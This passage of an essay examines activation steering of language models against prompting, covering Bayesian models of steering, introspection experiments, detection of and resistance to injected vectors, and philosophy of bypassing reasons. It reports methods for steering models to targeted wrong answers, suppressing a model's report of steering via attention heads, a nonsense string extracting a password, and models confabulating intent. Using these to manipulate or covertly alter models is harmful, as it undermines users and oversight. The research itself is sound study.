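The puzzle edit and the function vectors both count as activation steering, and both come from averaged activations. In the puzzle, later layers used the edited value according to its meaning. The function vectors also changed the answer, but they failed the tests that would have suggested a similar use. We therefore can't tell whether a vector gives a model content to work with or pushes it towards an output just from knowing that it was added to an activation.

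This complicates the arguments on both sides of the moral dispute. Step 4 and the critic's claim that steering bypasses reasons both rely on the assumption that steering is one kind of thing, which either matches prompting as a whole or doesn't. But an edit that supplies a phase may have more in common with a sentence stating the phase than with a function vector.

Still, supplying content differs from offering a reason. Suppose someone secretly alters an accountant's memory of a client's income. She calculates the tax correctly from the false figure, so the change affects her reasoning, but she had no chance to question the figure when it arrived. The puzzle model was in a somewhat similar position. The text still gave the phase as P, but in most cases the model continued as if it were R.

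A false statement in a prompt might work as well as editing the activation, since a model that reads R in its own notes may not check them either. One could test this by typing the wrong letter into the notes in some runs and editing the activation in others, then comparing how often the model goes back to the earlier moves and corrects the phase.

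## Behavioural experiments that combine in-context examples with steering

If prompting and steering do not differ in kind, as step 4 of the argument from shared mechanism claims, one should be able to substitute for the other. A model steered slightly towards a behaviour should need fewer examples in its prompt to adopt it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* and found a trade-off regular enough to fit a single equation. In their account, however, the examples act as evidence, while steering changes the model's prior belief.

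### Examples of a persona, with and without steering

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were things it would say, and measured the probability of "Yes" and "No". Before the question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions, each answered as one of five personas would answer it. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona would answer "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so the model could not match a persona by always answering "Yes".

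They also built a difference-in-means vector for each persona and added it at one layer, using 29 positive and negative strengths. They averaged the results for each combination of strength and number of examples over 100 random selections of examples.

Without steering, the first few examples usually had little effect on the probability of the persona's answer. With more examples, the probability rose quickly and levelled off near 100%. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed for this rise, and steering away from it increased the number.

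### Prior, evidence and log odds

The equation that describes these curves comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, so the prior odds that a given patient has it are 1 to 99. A test comes back positive ten times as often in patients with the disease as in patients without it. After a positive result, the odds are ten times higher, 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%.

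Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −4.6, the positive test adds 2.3, and the result is −2.3. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive log odds mean something is more likely than not.

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer as the persona would and that it should not. Their equation is

log odds = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

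Here *m* is the steering strength and *N* is the number of examples. The other four values are constants that the researchers fit separately for each model and persona:

- *b* is the prior, the log odds with no steering and no examples.
- *a* is how much each unit of steering strength adds.
- *γ* sets how much the examples count as evidence.
- *α* is between 0 and 1, and makes each further example count for less than the one before.

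Suppose, using invented numbers, that *b* = −4, *a* = 2, *γ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.5. Raising *N* to the power of 0.5 means taking its square root, so 64 examples add 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the log odds.

| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, *m* = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 128 | 1.7 | 84% | 3.7 | 97% |

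The unsteered model reaches even odds of giving the persona's answer at 64 examples. With steering at strength 1, it reaches them at 16. The steering adds 2 to the log odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 10 percentage points in the first row and by 38 in the next two. A small change in steering or in the number of examples can therefore suddenly change a model's behaviour when it is close to even odds.

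To test the equation, the researchers fitted its constants without data from some steering strengths, then predicted the model's answers at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. It was 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.98 for both Qwen 2.5 7B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The equation also predicted how many examples Llama 3.1 8B would need to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97.

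It also worked outside these personas. In one task, the examples swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the model had to learn the new meanings. The correlation was 0.96 for this task and 0.87 for traits that the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science.

### Why steering counts as a prior

Each example fits the persona, so the equation treats it as evidence for the persona and against the alternative. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier studies had found that extra examples help less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues added the discount *α*.

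Their reason for treating steering as a change in the prior is an assumption about how models store concepts. Suppose that a direction *d* in the activations represents the persona, and that the log odds depend on the activation *h* in the simplest way:

log odds = *d* · *h* + constant

Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *md*. This adds *m*(*d* · *d*) to the log odds, an amount that does not depend on *h* and is therefore the same for any text. For example, if *d* is (1, 0) and *m* is 1, steering raises *d* · *h* from 2 to 3 when *h* is (2, 5), and from −4 to −3 when *h* is (−4, 1).

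*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a paper about controlling what a model learns in the later stages of training, adopts this account. In its formulation, the evidence from a prompt depends on both the prompt and the question, while the steering term depends only on the steering strength.

### Two readings of the same sum

A defender of step 4 can point out that the effects of in-context examples and steering add up on one scale. A model with 16 examples and some steering can be exactly as likely to answer like the persona as a model with 64 examples and no steering. Steering could instead have made the model ignore its examples, or worked only when there were none.

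But very different influences can add up on one scale. Suppose a drug makes a juror more suspicious, so that three witnesses convince him of a defendant's guilt when he would otherwise have needed five. The drug has the same effect as two more witnesses, and we could put the drug and the witnesses in an equation like the one above, even though the drug gave him no testimony.

A critic of steering can use the same equation to argue that steering differs from evidence. Evidence changes a belief through its content. If the witnesses had said that the defendant was abroad, the juror would have been less likely to convict, but the drug would have had the same effect whatever they said. Steering seems to resemble the drug, since its term in the equation stays the same whatever the prompt contains.

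This distinction is not clear-cut, because a constant in a sum of log odds can come from any source. An instruction to answer like a psychopath, placed before the examples, might also add roughly the same amount whether 5 or 50 examples followed. It would then appear in the equation as a change in the prior, although it is part of the prompt. In the medical case, too, a doctor who orders a second test treats the odds after the first one as her new prior. We can use the equation to see that an influence did not vary with the examples, but not whether it was evidence that arrived earlier.

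### How good the evidence for the equation is

In the persona experiments, the examples in each prompt all supported the same persona. A Bayesian reasoner shown 40 answers from a psychopath and 24 from a kind person would treat the 24 as evidence against the psychopath persona. Bigelow and colleagues start from a formula that allows for this, but without contrary examples it reduces to the number of examples. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model would weigh conflicting evidence as the account implies.

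The examples also aren't arguments. Sixty-four answers from a psychopath are good evidence that the next answer should sound like a psychopath's, but they aren't a reason to be callous. Similarly, an actor can work out what sort of character he is playing from a few pages of a script without being persuaded that the character is right. So the equation may describe how a model identifies a role without describing how it responds to a reason for doing something.

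Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages, which can hide what happens in individual cases. An average probability of 50% could mean that the model gave the persona's answer a probability of about 50% with all 100 selections of examples, or that it gave a probability near 100% with half of them and near 0% with the rest. They say that the equation fits averages better than it fits the raw data, and compare this with research in which groups of people judge well although the individuals do not.

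The test that produced the correlation of 0.98 was also fairly easy. The equation predicted results at new steering strengths, but the researchers had already fitted it to the same persona at nearby strengths. Many of the probabilities are also close to 100%, where any curve that rises and levels off will be roughly right. Still, for each persona and model, the equation accounts for 725 averages with only four constants, so the regularity is real.

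A model that only copied the pattern of recent answers might also produce a curve that rises and levels off, so a good fit doesn't prove that the model infers anything. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) addresses this problem with a task in which a model must learn which items in a network are connected. It fits an equation of much the same form, and also tests whether the model needs more evidence before it accepts a more complex hypothesis. According to the paper, a model that only matched patterns could not show this preference for simple hypotheses.

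Tests of whether models follow Bayes' rule have given mixed results. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 artificial processes, each of which moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at every step. An ideal observer would work out from the symbols how likely each hidden state was. The researchers could read these probabilities from the models' activations with a simple linear formula, which accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layers. When they edited the part of the activations that held the probabilities, the models predicted about as well as before, whereas control edits made the predictions much worse.

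Other studies compare models' answers with Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate the rule when they revise beliefs in context. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on evidence that arrived over several turns of a conversation, and found that the models' updates matched the rule only occasionally, though larger models did better. These results are compatible with a model holding nearly correct probabilities in its activations on a different task. One proof shows that an ideal predictor can learn from examples by implicit Bayesian inference, but it assumes a special kind of training data and, as the philosophical paper *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes, does not establish that ordinary prompts work this way.

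Steering fits the account only up to a certain strength. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer fell back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. If steering simply raised the prior, very strong steering should have made that answer almost certain. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such strong edits push the activations outside the region where the model represents beliefs in the simple way they assume. In Phi-4-mini, another small open model, steering had no clear effect at any strength. They offer several possible explanations, including that the vector failed to capture the persona and that the model stores beliefs differently. The account would be easier to test if it predicted which models steering would fail on.

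### The same belief from different activations

Mishra and colleagues, who proved that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt, object to the Bayesian account. They call it a useful abstraction but argue that examples and steering are not equivalent as mechanisms. In their test, adding examples to the prompt moved the activations further from the steered ones, even though the prompted model began to behave like the steered one with 32 or 64 examples.

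A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the account describes beliefs, not activations. Bigelow and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it follows and from the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For example, a calculator that works in decimal and one that works in binary both get 42 when they add 17 and 25, although their circuits go through different states.

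This reply meets the objection only if the two methods produce the same belief, and getting the same answer to one question is weak evidence that they do. Two people may both think a bridge is safe, one because she has read the inspection reports and the other because a hypnotist told him so. If an engineer then finds a crack, they may react very differently. To find out whether a steered model and a prompted one share a belief, researchers need to see how each responds to new evidence.

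### How much evidence a belief is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran this test using coin tosses. They distinguish the content of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how much evidence it is worth. Someone who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both expect heads half the time. For an observer who starts with no view about the coin, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is

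(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The two people's beliefs have the same content but different weights, so one more head raises the first person's probability from 50% to 3/5, or 60%, but the second person's only to 22/43, or about 51%.

To measure the weight of a belief, the researchers gave a model a belief about a coin, added new tosses, and compared how much of the old belief remained with how far the new tosses moved it. For example, if an ideal observer sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, the old tosses count four times as much as the new ones in its updated prediction. Multiplying that ratio by the 16 new tosses gives the weight of the old belief, 64 tosses.

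For the steering test, they built a difference-in-means vector from records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added or subtracted it at the last few tokens of a record of 16 tosses. They made this edit once and did not edit later tokens. It changed the model's prediction for the next toss by about as much as the predictions differed between the two kinds of real record, or more, except in some of the edits to only four tokens. Then they added 16 new tosses or, as a control, a passage of the same length about a town library. The table shows how much of the original effect was left, with ranges covering different versions of the edit.

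| Model | Steering, after 16 tosses | Real record, after 16 tosses | Steering, after the library passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5% to 12% | 42% | 156% to 166% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% to 24% | 43% | 100% to 107% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 34% to 61% | 29% | 59% to 60% |

An ideal observer would keep 53% after the new tosses, but in the two smaller models the belief from steering disappeared almost entirely. The library passage left the belief in place and even strengthened it in Llama, so the extra text did not cause the loss.

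In two models, evidence shifted a steered belief about coin tosses more readily than a belief based on a real record. A critic of steering might have expected evidence not to shift the steered belief at all. The result also bears on whether a model steered at a single token would drop its emojis when the user corrected the reader's age, though it covers only coin tosses.

Qwen3.8 27B kept the steered belief about as well as the real one, or better. Most of its layers carry forward a running state instead of attending to all the earlier tokens, which may be why the steered belief lasted. It is also newer and larger than the other two models, so Li and colleagues can't tell which difference explains the result.

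When the vector was instead added at every token, steering continued while the model read the new tosses, and the new evidence did not remove its effect. In Llama, the effect was a constant addition to the log odds, as predicted by the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, who also steered at every token. In Qwen3.8 27B, the effect grew as more tosses arrived, which the equation does not predict. Whether steering acts as a prior therefore depends on how long it stays on.

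None of the edits Li and colleagues tried gave a belief more weight. They took the difference between the activations on 64 tosses and on 8, and added it to the activations on a record of 8. In Llama, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long one. In Qwen3.8 27B, the short record was worth 2 to 3 tosses and the long one 21. A result from Bigelow and colleagues suggests the same limitation. When they scaled all their vectors to the same length, those built from prompts with examples before the question had a weaker effect than those built from the question alone. A vector from many examples does not seem to carry the support that the examples gave.

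Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence behind a belief afresh each time from the text they can attend to, rather than storing a count. If the text includes a record of tosses, the model can weigh the earlier tosses against the new ones. After a single steering edit, the text contains nothing that supports the new belief. If they are right, giving a model evidence differs from steering it to the conclusion that the evidence supports.

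But prompts often fail the same test. An ideal observer would treat a list of 64 coin tosses and a sentence stating how many were heads as the same evidence. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list counted as 20 to 53 tosses of evidence and the sentence as 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

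Some prompts make models ignore evidence. The researchers told the models to assume a certain probability of heads, in the strongest version "regardless of any observations". When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, none of the six models tested this way changed its answer in response to the observed tosses. The models may just have been following the instruction, but such a prompt is closer to a fixed prior than to evidence, and the effect of a single steering edit in Llama was far easier to overturn. The distinction between prior and evidence therefore separates some prompts from others, as well as prompting from steering.

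The list and the sentence had nearly the same weight when the models reasoned in writing before answering. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. In either form, 64 tosses then counted as between 58 and 67. The models also followed the written total when they had miscounted. So they seem to weigh evidence best when it is in words or numbers they can refer back to, even ones they wrote themselves.

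## Experiments on whether models detect, report or resist steering

A language model may be able to question a claim in its prompt but have no reason to question a state implanted by steering. If it could distinguish an implanted state from one caused by text, or correct the implanted state, prompting and steering would differ for the model itself, however similar their effects on its activations.

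So far, models report steering only some of the time, and several confuse it with the effects of a prompt. Training can make them much better at reporting steering, but it did not make them better at resisting it in the one study that tested this.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the best-known experiments, which used Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activation when other words replaced "bread" in the prompt.

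Lindsey then told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its mind on only some trials, and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" On injection trials, Lindsey added a vector at every token from just before this question to the end of the answer. This is ordinary activation steering, which Lindsey calls "concept injection" when it is used to test whether the model reports it.

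An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have identified the concept by reading its own answer. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

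Sometimes the model denied any injection, but the vector still affected its answer. With the vector for "ocean", it once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. Ordinary steering comes with no such explanation, so models probably report it far less than 20% of the time.

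In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, and they conclude that the later stages of training mostly bring out the ability.

### Making a planted word seem intended

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether steering could change what a model claims to have intended. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the answer on Claude's behalf, for example "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say that or had said it by accident, and Claude usually called it an accident.

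Lindsey then repeated the test with the vector for bread added to the earlier sentence, as if Claude had been thinking of bread before the planted answer. Opus 4.1 less often described the word as unintended, and in some cases made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the planted answer did not have a similar effect. Lindsey concludes that the model compares a word with its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intended.

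The vector implanted something like an intention, and the model defended it as its own. This is a strong example for critics of steering, but the model may have been right about its state and wrong only about where that state came from. In a related test with the same kind of injection, Claude models could often name the injected word when Lindsey asked what they were thinking about. With the vector in place, Opus 4.1 might therefore have answered "bread" even if the word had not been planted. It would be useful to know whether mentioning a bakery earlier in the prompt could also make the model claim a planted "bread" as intended.

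### When "yes" doesn't mean that the model detected anything

A steering vector can make a model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally scores "no" 3 points higher than "yes", both when asked whether it detects an injected thought and when asked whether Paris is in Japan. If the vector adds 4 points to "yes", the model will report an injected thought, but it will also say that Paris is in Japan.

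*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) concludes that this kind of shift entirely explains the apparent success in its yes-or-no test. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same problem in small open models. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts and for a factual question whose correct answer was "no". Such a shift doesn't explain Lindsey's results, because Opus 4.1 gave no more "yes" answers than usual when Lindsey added the same vectors during unrelated questions.

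Naming the right concept is weak evidence too, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in any answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection but not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result. Ferrara edited the internals of eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen edited run would give a stronger report of a change than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models averaged 0.5007. Yet in the two models where Ferrara tried it, a simple classifier identified edited runs from their activations with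 75% and 96% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an edit. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that information about an injection appeared in a model's middle layers and weakened before reaching the answer.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, got much better results from models of similar size. They gave a model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector to one or none, and asked for the label of the altered token or "none". Qwen3 4B found the right token in 54% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. A general shift towards "yes" can't explain these results, because "yes" wasn't an option.

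The two results are compatible, since Zou and colleagues gave the models a much easier task. They tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located best in a trial run. The models also raised false alarms, and Llama correctly answered "none" in only 63% of runs without an injection. So small models can report some edits under favourable conditions, but they don't seem to have a general ability to report their internal states.

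Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to attention heads. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether it reported a change, and one or two later heads helped select the token. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to their values from an unaltered run, the models answered "none" more often, although the injection was still there. An engineer could therefore steer a model while making it less likely to report the steering.

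### Telling an injection from an instruction

The argument from shared mechanism is about steering and prompts, so whether a model can tell those two apart matters more than whether it can tell steering from no influence. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment. In these trials, they left the activations unchanged and put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt, just before the explanation of the experiment.

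Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could choose only between an injected thought and no injection. But they reported an injected thought in many trials with the instruction too. Singh and colleagues then gave the models three options: an injection, a manipulation of the text, or neither. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma 3 27B also did well with two options and failed with three.

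Singh and colleagues conclude that these reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They add that even a model that passed their test might not be monitoring itself, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large could detect many injections.

This gives limited support to step 4, that prompting and steering do not differ in kind, because two influences with the same aim led to similar reports. However, the model could read the instruction in its prompt, so a model that reported an injection had also failed to use that text. The instruction "You are obsessed with X" also gives no reason for the obsession, and a model might be better at telling a vector from an argument.

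Other tests do separate vectors from text. When Lindsey added a vector to the tokens of an unrelated sentence, Claude models could often both copy the sentence word for word and name the injected concept. The vector had therefore not simply worked like an extra word. Zou and colleagues replaced one of their ten tokens with the concept word instead of injecting a vector, and the models rarely picked it out. Neither test compared a vector with an instruction or an argument.

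### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections after training, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models raised a false alarm in this test.

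The models had learned to detect a certain kind of vector rather than steering in general. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rates were high for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as difference-in-means vectors, and close to zero for others of the same length. Random vectors went undetected, probably in part because the model was trained to ignore them.

The researchers then tested whether models that could detect steering were better at resisting it. They steered five of the models towards a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions, before and after the training. The table shows how often each model detected an injected concept and how often it gave the targeted wrong answer in the separate factual test.

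| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Wrong answer before training | Wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after the training. This doesn't show that detecting a vector makes a model more susceptible to it. Strong steering often turned the original models' answers into nonsense, which can't contain the targeted wrong answer, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with, even without steering, from 1% to 23%.

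Still, detecting the steering did not visibly protect the models from its effects. Likewise, a patient may know that an anaesthetic is working and be unable to stay awake. If engaging a model's reasons requires that the model can reject what it is offered, then steering does not engage its reasons merely because the model can report the vector.

### Correcting course in mid-answer

A model can sometimes recover from steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, even though the steering was still on.

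Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Instructing Llama to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised the share of answers that improved on the first attempt from 3.8% to 14.8%.

The model can restart without detecting the vector, because it can read what it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginnings of off-topic answers as if it had written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

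Reading its own text does not fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic after restarting. The researchers scored how well Llama continued an answer under steering, depending on what came before:

- With no earlier text, the continuation scored 8.7.
- After on-topic text written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from internal resistance to the vector, or a correction such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" may be an especially effective kind of text.

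These recoveries suggest that a steered model can sometimes compare its output with the user's request and reject it instead of following the vector. This works best when the vector produces something obviously out of place. A sycophantic answer about the merits of eating only dessert still fits the question, so the model has no change of topic to react to. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering towards harmful or dishonest answers for future work.

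### What a report can show about reasons

Even if a model reliably detected steering, this wouldn't prove that steering bypassed its reasons, because people notice arguments too. A juror knows that a lawyer is trying to persuade him and can still weigh what she says. Failure to detect an influence doesn't prove that it engaged reasons either. Patients may be more willing to have an operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die, without realising that the wording influenced them.

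People can also be wrong about influences on their own choices. Ferrara cites psychological research in which people gave plausible but invented explanations of their thinking, or failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. Claude's explanation of why it thought of bread looks like the same kind of mistake. Such mistakes don't show that people never respond to reasons, so they can't show that models never do.

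Models also misreport influences that don't involve steering. According to Ferrara, earlier studies found that models' step-by-step explanations systematically misreport the causes of their behaviour. Singh and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, with a random weight on each of five features. The training data never stated these weights. The weights the model reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, although it may have been recalling a fact it had learned about itself in training. The experiment tested an influence from training, so it doesn't show how well models report the influence of a prompt.

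A prompted model can explain some of its behavior without introspection, by rereading its prompt. If a user asks why an answer is full of emojis, the model can cite the line "the reader is six". A model steered with the emoji vector has to detect the vector or make up a reason. Rereading helps only with what the prompt states, however. The order of the examples in a prompt can also change an answer, and the model can't discover this effect by rereading the examples.

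### States that a model can put into words

Researchers could check whether a steering vector affects the internal states that a model reasons with, instead of asking the model about the vector. The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find such states. For each word in the vocabulary, the method computes the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, most raises the chance that the model will produce that word now or later. A strong activation along the direction for "France" means that the model is ready to mention France, even if it never does.

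These states seem to matter for more than speech. Anthropic explains in a summary of the research that once "France" is active in this way, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked all such states, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The method is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

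Some of the states look like assessments of an outside influence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, for example, the active words showed that it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it through text. In another example, the word "but" became active when researchers planted an answer that went against a model's preferences, so a model may register an objection that it doesn't express.

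The same method could show whether a steering vector gives a model a concept to reason with. If a vector built from prompts about children works by introducing the idea of a child, "child" should become active before the model decides whether to use emojis. But much of what a prompt does, such as setting the answer's grammar and style, also happens outside these states, so some prompts might fail this test and some vectors might pass it.

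## Philosophical accounts of engaging and bypassing an agent's reasons

The objection that steering bypasses a model's reasons comes from a debate about people. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether changing someone's mind with a drug or an electrode is worse than changing it with words and, if so, why. Some of their answers would group certain prompts with steering vectors.

### Mechanisms that respond to reasons

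John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book on when people are morally responsible for their actions, gives the best-known account of responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza take the process that produced an action, which they call its mechanism, and ask what the same process would have produced if the reasons had been different.

Say a smoker reads the figures on lung cancer and throws his cigarettes away. If the figures had shown no risk, the same process of thinking it over would have led him to keep them, so the process responds to reasons. A muscle spasm would have made him drop them whatever the figures showed.

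Fischer and Ravizza separate recognising reasons from acting on them. The mechanism that produces an action must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, but it is enough that one sufficient reason would lead it to produce a different action. A smoker who knows that his health is a reason to stop, but would stop only if the next cigarette were certain to kill him, still meets this standard. So a language model would not fail it just because the model sometimes doesn't act on a reason it recognises or responds inconsistently.

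An influence can use the mechanism by which an agent responds to reasons, bypass it, or alter it. A doctor who shows a smoker the figures on health risks uses the mechanism. An electrode that makes the smoker's hand drop the cigarette bypasses it. A drug that leaves the smoker unable to take any health risk seriously alters it, and affects every later decision that depends on it. An alteration can also improve the mechanism, as when coffee helps a tired juror follow the evidence.

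Brain stimulation that makes a craving fade is harder to classify. The patient may then think carefully about whether to smoke and decide not to, so his decision-making mechanism is working normally. But the craving did not fade in response to any reason. Whether the stimulation bypassed his reasons depends on whether we ask about the craving or the decision. The same ambiguity affects steering, because a model's later layers always process the edited activation in some way.

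Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own, which depends partly on its history. They intend this to exclude cases in which someone secretly implants a new way of making decisions. It is unclear how to apply the requirement to language models, since developers produced all of a model's mechanisms by training it.

### Direct and indirect influence

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish direct from indirect influences on the mind. As Thomas Douglas explains in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* (2018), indirect influences reach a person through the senses and then psychological processes. Direct influences, such as a magnetic coil held over someone's head, reach the brain without passing through either. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), Bublitz and Merkel propose a legal right to mental self-determination. Douglas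 and Forsberg (2021) discuss this proposal and the case for such a right.

According to the philosopher Neil Levy, Bublitz and Merkel object to direct interventions because they produce mental states that the person has less control over and that reflect less of who the person is.

Prompts and steering are easy to tell apart by their route into a language model, since text is the nearest thing the model has to sensory input and a steering vector enters somewhere else. But route isn't all that matters. A nonsense string that makes a model reveal a password also enters as text, and it gives the model no more reason to comply than a vector does. Bublitz and Merkel's definition of indirect influence has a second part, about psychological processes, which is harder to apply. As Douglas notes, they don't commit themselves to counting every influence that involves perception as indirect.

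Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer, who write about moral enhancement, think the distinction between direct and indirect means matters only when it corresponds to how actively the person takes part. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* (2015) gives cognitive behavioural therapy as an example of an active means, because it works only if the patient makes an effort over time. Deep brain stimulation is passive because it requires very little of the patient.

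In *Moral Enhancement*, from the same symposium, Schermer and Focquaert (2015) discuss the worry that passive interventions can take effect suddenly. They recommend warning people beforehand and counselling them afterwards, so they can reflect on the change and perhaps come to endorse it. In *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, Gaus replies that such participation is "either rare or worthless".

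Effort also seems a poor guide to whether an influence offers reasons. A smoker who glances at a headline about lung cancer receives a reason without effort. If he instead snaps a rubber band against his wrist at every craving, he works hard to condition himself, but he learns nothing about smoking from the pain.

(Some philosophers use the same words for a different distinction. Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, calls an intervention direct if it aims at particular ideas, motives or behaviours, and indirect if it makes people more reliable at reaching the right ones. By this definition, a lecture against smoking and an anti-smoking drug would both be direct.)

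Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, found that the public was significantly more troubled by moral enhancement with drugs than by methods without them. This suggests that many people feel the distinction between engaging and bypassing reasons, though they might be reacting to drugs in general.

### Levy's parity principle

Levy rejects all these attempts to show that the means of intervening in a mind matter in themselves. Under his parity principle, only an intervention's effect on the agent is morally relevant.

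One of Levy's arguments relies on the extended mind thesis, the view that a person's mind can include things outside the head. For someone with severe memory loss, a notebook may do the job of memory. If the notebook is part of its owner's mind, a thief who rewrites it has interfered with the owner's mind without touching the brain. *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (Levy, 2007) argues that brain interventions therefore can't be especially problematic just because they are internal. *Against Strong Ethical Parity* denies that such theories support parity, but suggests another possible reason for it.

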